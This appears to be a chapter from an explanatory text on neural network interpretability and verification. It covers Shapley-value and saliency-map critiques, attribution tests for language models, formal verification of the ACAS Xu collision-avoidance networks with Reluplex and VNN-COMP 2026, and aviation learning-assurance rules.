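To cover a whole range of inputs, the analyst needs a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose she knows that a price network's estimate never changes by more than 5,000 dollars per square metre. She runs the network for areas of 100, 102 and so on up to 120 square metres, keeping the other inputs fixed. Every area in that range is within one square metre of a tested one, so these 11 runs determine every estimate to within 5,000 dollars.

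For a deep network, she rarely has a useful limit of this kind. She can calculate one by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, but the result is usually far too high, for the same reason that Mu and Klabjan's step size was far too small.

The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray, and assume that the output changes no faster than the pixels do. Under that assumption, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the pixels by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. The test detects such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and gives no false alarms. The answer applies only to that X-ray, but it comes with a guarantee for this question, which the attribution does not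 provide.

### Importance in the logical sense

Another criticism of Shapley values starts from a logical definition of relevance. A set of inputs explains a decision if fixing their values guarantees the decision and no smaller subset does. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva ask whether Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant inputs, or none to relevant ones.

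Both can happen in one small example. A bank gives every applicant with a guarantor a risk grade of 1. Applicants without one get grade 0 if they have a job and grade 4 if they don't. Half of all applicants have a guarantor, half have a job, and the two are independent, so the average grade is 1.5. For an applicant with both, the contributions to the grade are:

| Order in which the inputs become known | Guarantor | Job |
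|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, then job | −½ | 0 |
| Job, then guarantor | +½ | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −½ |

Having a guarantor is enough to ensure grade 1, and having a job makes no difference to anyone with a guarantor. Yet the guarantor has a Shapley value of 0 and the job has a value of −½.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that the flaw is fundamental, since it affects exact Shapley values as well as approximations. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the earlier demonstration relied on enumerating every function of a few inputs, which doesn't scale. It is therefore unclear how often the conflict matters in large networks. A defender could reply that the Shapley value was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. It is the average change in the expected grade, and the guarantor's two contributions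 happen to cancel. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an applicant who takes a zero to mean that her guarantor made no difference would still be misled.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that if equally good models rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across the models and also place every input above or below every other. The two price models fitted to area and number of rooms are an example. The paper proposes averaging attributions over many models, which makes them more stable but leaves closely correlated inputs roughly tied. The average also no longer describes the single model the bank uses.

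### Random weights and random labels

A more basic requirement is that an attribution depend on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Researchers draw attributions for these networks as pictures called saliency maps. In one test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they compared the maps from a network trained on correct labels with those from a network trained to fit random labels.

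Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to mark the important regions, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. It failed because its maps hardly changed when random values replaced the weights. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

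For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, a bird in the original photograph remained visible after they randomised many layers. One reason is that the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline the picture remains visible whatever the network does. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights.

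Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the task may have caused the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and a correct method would give similar maps for both. In one task they designed, each image contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so it passed the sanity check.

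Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. A map of random noise does very well on the test, because two such maps have nothing in common. A faithful map, meanwhile, may stay similar after the upper layers are randomised, because if the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake can't affect the output, however random the layers above are. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test.

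The result of such a test also depends on how similarity is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared maps from the SplitLRP method before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00, which would suggest that the maps had not changed, but a measure of structural similarity gave only 0.45 to 0.56. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient. Given the replies, even "necessary" seems too strong for the usual version of the test, though a map that barely changes still needs an explanation.

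### Language models

To test attribution on language models, researchers usually delete or mask the tokens with the highest scores and measure how much the probability of the original answer falls. When a model reasons before answering, the prompt affects the answer partly through the reasoning it generates. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence through the generated text instead of measuring only the prompt's direct effect on the answer.

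Its experiments added this step to five existing methods and tested them on 500 examples from two question sets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The graph improved the score in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. Across four models, the average gain on mathematics problems was 16 per cent. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results show that the graph is better than direct attribution at finding tokens whose removal matters.

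The tests also have faults. Some keep more of a token's content the higher its score, then check whether the model's answer stays the same. A method that gave every token a score of 0.9 would do well because nearly the whole prompt would be kept, even though the method hadn't identified which tokens matter. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by comparing methods only when they keep the same amount of information. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with five others on six models but uses only seven prompts, so its results could depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

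*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attributions on biographies and found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. If a model learned where someone was born, it may give the right town without the sentence that states it, so the test can't show whether the model used that sentence when it was there.

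Like influence-directed explanations, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores a model's internal parts. It learns which attention heads and other components to keep. Its evaluation measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the selected parts work normally, averaged over selections of different sizes. A score of 1 matches the full model's preference. With about 2,000 gradient computations each, the method averaged about 2.0 across four groups of tasks and integrated gradients averaged 1.2. Their scores were close on simple subject–verb agreement (1.12 and 1.10) but differed widely on a set of science questions (3.29 and 1.12).

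A score of 3.29 means that the selected parts favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does. Like the reduced networks that recognised more chainsaws, this score is evidence that the method finds parts that help. But predicting the whole model's behaviour also requires knowing about the parts that work against the right answer.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution as one whose scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated set of changes to the input or to the model's internal variables. The changes must also be of a kind included in the model's training. Gradients fail this standard because the slope at one point needn't match the effect of a larger change, and deletion fails because it creates text unlike the training data. Training a model on partly masked text makes masking a fair test, but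 only the developer can do this.

### Faults that attribution has found

The strongest case for attribution is that it has helped people find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they require. Most of the attributions made sense. For example, "how many" counted towards a numerical answer. But the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. A test score could easily miss this fault, because the irrelevant cue gives the right answer whenever "charles" also happens to appear in the test set's yes-or-no questions.

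In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. Investigating this revealed that the network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. Because of this design flaw, all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed equally to the prediction.

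The impossibility theorem doesn't undermine either discovery, because neither depended on attribution as proof. The researchers confirmed the chemistry fault by examining the network's structure. An analyst could check the first fault by replacing "charles" with other names and running the network again. Developers who must explain a network's outputs to a regulator, as in aviation, could also use attribution to choose which changes to test.

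## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and the rules for certifying one

Testing a network on selected inputs can reveal faults but can't prove that there are none. For a small network, a program can sometimes prove that the output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region. Researchers call this formal verification. They often test their methods on networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

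### A table too large for the aircraft

Every second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft and calculated a score for each advisory in 120 million situations. Seven numbers describe a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

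Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers shrank it by a factor of 180. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted a version small enough to run on existing ones, which meant less than about 120 megabytes.

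A linear model did hardly better at predicting the table's scores than giving every situation the average score. Its typical error was 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6 per cent of situations. A deep network with about 600,000 weights, which took up 2.4 megabytes, did so in 2 per cent of situations.

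Squared error, the usual loss, didn't work well for training this network because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore increased the penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. With this loss, the network reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turns, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with squared error.

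The network took 50 times as long as the table to give an advisory, which was too slow for an old computer that might have to handle 30 intruders at once. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories. Each has five inputs and about 11,000 weights, and the program needs to run only one in any given situation. The researchers then simulated 10 million encounters, including sensor errors.

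| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Probability of reversing a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, smoother training scores | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| 45 networks, final version | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first version of the network led to a quarter more near collisions than the table did, although its advisories looked similar when plotted. One cause was a penalty that made some of the table's scores drop sharply. A small network can't match such a drop closely without making errors elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the program add it back with a formula.

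The other cause was the new loss. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores before it chooses an advisory, and training with this loss had pushed the best score so far from the others that the adjustments had too little effect. The researchers corrected this by training on the choices the table makes after the adjustments. The final version seems about as safe as the table, since chance could explain a difference of 21 near collisions. But as Julian and colleagues acknowledge, even millions of simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

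### Checking every input at once

A toy network with two units shows how a program can cover infinitely many inputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to know how large y can get. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This limit is valid but too high, because the two units can't both output 1 for the same input, and interval arithmetic doesn't account for that.

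She can find the true limit by splitting the problem according to which input is larger. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit outputs zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true limit is therefore 1.

Modern tools avoid some of this splitting by bounding each unit with a straight line. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. For the toy network, the two lines add up to

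(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

so the straight lines give the true limit without any splitting. They don't always do so. If the engineer adds a third unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), to the output, the true limit is still 1, but she has to split twice to prove it.

| Method | Proved upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 3 |
| Straight lines | 2 |
| Straight lines, after splitting on which input is larger | 1.5 |
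| The same, after also splitting on whether the third unit is active | 1 |

Each further split can double the number of cases, so a network with n units may require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

For a linear model, the engineer can find the highest output over a range of inputs with one calculation. She sets each input with a positive weight to its maximum and each input with a negative weight to its minimum. For houses of 50 to 200 square metres that are up to 100 years old, the price model from the first section gives at most 3,000 × 200 − 1,000 × 0 + 50,000 = 650,000 dollars. A model with a million inputs would need only a million multiplications. But a linear model couldn't reproduce the ACAS Xu table, so it would have been useless for this task despite the easy proof.

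### What Katz and colleagues proved

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early version of the 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. They also proved that checking properties of this kind is NP-complete, like the training problem that Blum and Rivest studied, so no method is likely to be fast for every ReLU network.

Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. It writes the weighted sums as linear equations and solves them with the simplex method, a standard technique for linear programming. At first it allows a unit's output to differ from what the ReLU would give, then it repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after repairing that unit several times. It also narrows the range of each unit's input, which often shows whether the unit must be on or must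 be off. After the program had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the narrower ranges often settled all the others.

The researchers checked ten properties. The table shows seven of them, with the total running time over all the networks checked.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
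| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: always "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: always "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
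| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The other three properties held for every network checked. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. For one input, they proved in 6 seconds that changes of up to 0.01 in any of the five numbers would not change the advisory. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took about four hours. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

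### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have improved much since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One set of problems consisted of 186 combinations of a network and one of the original ten ACAS Xu properties. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 problems included the ones Reluplex had not solved.

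The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The number of weights alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is.

| Networks | Weights per network | Inputs that can vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks its images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
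| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

Tools did worse on six image classifiers whose developer had trained them to make verification easier. The best tool solved 38 of 60 problems, although the organisers had deliberately included many hard ones. The training also lowers accuracy. One of these networks classifies 83.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and for 66 per cent of the images a tool can also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. A network trained for a limit of 8 steps classifies 57 per cent correctly, and only 35 per cent of the images have such a proof.

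Each of these proofs covers only the immediate surroundings of one photograph, so they don't remove the problem of distribution shift.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights. LLaMA2-70B, a language model from 2023, has about 500 times as many. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which their developers reduced to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights to make verification feasible.

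*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that the most likely next token from the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers that encode the text change by up to 0.002. The method succeeded for 40 per cent of 50 examples. These certificates rest partly on experiment, because the error estimates include a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 1.5 the method certified 54 per cent, but the researchers needed a factor of 2 to eliminate false certificates from their tests.

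Faster verification tools alone wouldn't make frontier models as verifiable as ACAS Xu networks. Each input to an ACAS Xu network is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody knows how to write "asks for permission before using an outside service" as a set of inequalities on a language model's inputs and outputs.

### What a proof leaves out

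A property chosen for verification may not be the right one to require. Property 2 had seemed reasonable when 35 networks violated it, and the developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear" the worst score even if the intruder is far away.

Property 3 holds for every network checked, but that is weak evidence of safety. The property covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof rules out an obviously wrong advisory, but it doesn't show that the system warned the aircraft in time. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their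 method with one that checks whether following the advisories avoids a collision.

The proof also covers only the network, while the advisory depends on the rest of the system. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several possible positions for the intruder and chooses the advisory with the best weighted average score. Suppose it considers two equally likely positions, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, and that the network gives these scores:

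| Intruder's position | "Clear" | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly right | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Low scores are better, so "clear" has the best average score even though it isn't the best advisory for either position. A proof that the network never prefers "clear" in this region therefore doesn't prove that the system never advises it. Property 5 avoids this problem, because if "strong right" has the best score at every possible position, it also has the best average. But ACAS Xu adjusts the scores before choosing, so a proof about the advisory would have to cover the adjustments too. And if the sensors place the intruder outside the region, the proof doesn't cover the network's answer.

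Rounding is another problem. Verification methods usually treat a network as an exact function of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In the toy network, y can reach exactly 1, so the proof leaves no margin for rounding. In a larger network with such a tight limit, the computed output could slightly exceed it. The verification tool rounds too. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

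The competition's organisers tightened their rules on rounding in 2026. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if its input satisfies the stated conditions exactly and its output violates the property when a fixed reference program runs the network. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

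Verification tools can also have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Learning assurance

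To certify conventional aircraft software, engineers show that each part of the code implements a requirement. They can't do this for a trained network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence about how developers chose the data, trained the network and tested it. It calls this learning assurance.

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that a system can be harder to trust in critical situations when it learns its behaviour from samples. The report comes from a two-year research project by Airbus Protect and two partners. EASA says the project aimed to find concrete ways for developers to meet the requirements of learning assurance.

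Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. On the way down, they turn requirements into a design and then into code. On the way up, they test the code, the assembled parts and finally the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second dip for training, which turns the V into a W:

1. Define the requirements and the operating conditions.
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Choose the type of model and the training method.
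4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model.
6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Verify the converted model.
8. Check the data, the training and the requirements again.

The middle peak of the W is step 5. Conversion can change the model, for example by rounding the weights to fewer digits, so a proof about the version on the developer's computer may not hold for the version on the aircraft. Engineers therefore verify the model again in step 7.

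Testing alone can't provide enough evidence for the most critical functions. Aviation authorities generally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about three billion hours of representative flight without such a failure. So developers also design the rest of the aircraft so that one wrong output from the network is unlikely to cause an accident. For example, a conventional program might check the network's advice or take over when the network is unreliable.

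### From operating conditions to explanations

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center, applies such a framework to a collision-avoidance network. The ACAS Xu networks illustrate what the framework's main parts could involve.

The operational design domain is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work. For ACAS Xu, it could start with the ranges that Katz and colleagues used for property 7 (distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second). It would also need to cover conditions that aren't inputs to the network, such as how large the sensor errors are, how sharply other aircraft turn, and whether the aircraft itself can turn at 3 degrees per second.

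The data must be accurate and represent this whole domain, and developers must keep the final test data separate from the training data. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case for coverage because each small network trained on about 2.7 million situations, spread over a grid that covers its five inputs, and the table supplied a score for each. The researchers trained the large network on the whole table and tested it on the same situations, so its 2 per cent disagreement with the table is a training error. It remains uncertain what the networks do between grid points and whether the table is right.

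Most planned uses of machine learning in aviation don't have such a table. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of recognising surroundings in poor visibility. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image could take only two values, there would be more than 10⁹²⁴ possible images. Developers have to rely on a sample, and the error limits from held-out tests or generalisation bounds apply only to flights that resemble that sample.

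During flight, a monitor should check whether the inputs are still within the operational design domain. For an ACAS Xu network, a program can compare the five inputs with their permitted ranges. Because the training grid covers all combinations of inputs, a range check works better here than it did for the converted warehouse, where it wasn't enough.

A monitor for camera images has to estimate how unusual each image is, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that, of all unfamiliar images, the monitor misses 5 per cent and the network misclassifies 40 per cent. If these failures are independent, 2 per cent of unfamiliar images lead to an undetected error. If they tend to happen on the same images, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent. The developer therefore has to test the monitor and the network together.

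A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect when the correct advisory for those inputs has changed. The ACAS Xu table depends on assumptions about how other aircraft fly. If a new type of drone turns more sharply than the table's designers assumed, all five inputs could stay within their ranges while the scores become wrong. To detect this, an operator has to investigate what happened after the advisories, including near collisions.

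Learning assurance also calls for explanations. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand why a network gave an output, while pilots need to know whether to act on it. Because the collision-avoidance network has only five inputs, engineers can fix three and plot the advisory for every value of the other two. Julian and colleagues used such plots to find where their networks differed from the table. For networks that take camera images, developers may have to use attribution, but its scores often fail to predict the effect of changing an input. A pilot controlling a drone remotely may find the intruder's position and expected path more useful than the scores.

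### Rules still in draft

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. They would apply first to the aviation fields named in Article 108 of the Act and could later extend to others. EASA published them as a Notice of Proposed Amendment, a non-binding draft for public comment, and planned a second proposal for 2026.

Industry is writing its own standard, with guidelines for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning and for showing that they are safe. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are developing it as ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. According to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the draft opened for comment on 1 August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target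 for publication. EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

EASA's 2024 guidance, which preceded the proposal, covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, meaning learning from examples with or without known answers, and requires the weights to stay fixed once the system is in use. It therefore excludes reinforcement learning and systems that keep learning in flight. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027, so that standard probably won't fully cover reinforcement learning either.

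The ACAS Xu networks were trained on a table of known scores and no longer change, so they would fit within these limits. A network trained by trial and error in a simulator would fall outside them, even if it had the same structure and gave the same advisories. A verification tool would treat the two alike, because it checks only the finished weights.

In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) similarly says that uses such as collision avoidance have great potential, but that it is still uncertain how to certify them with confidence.
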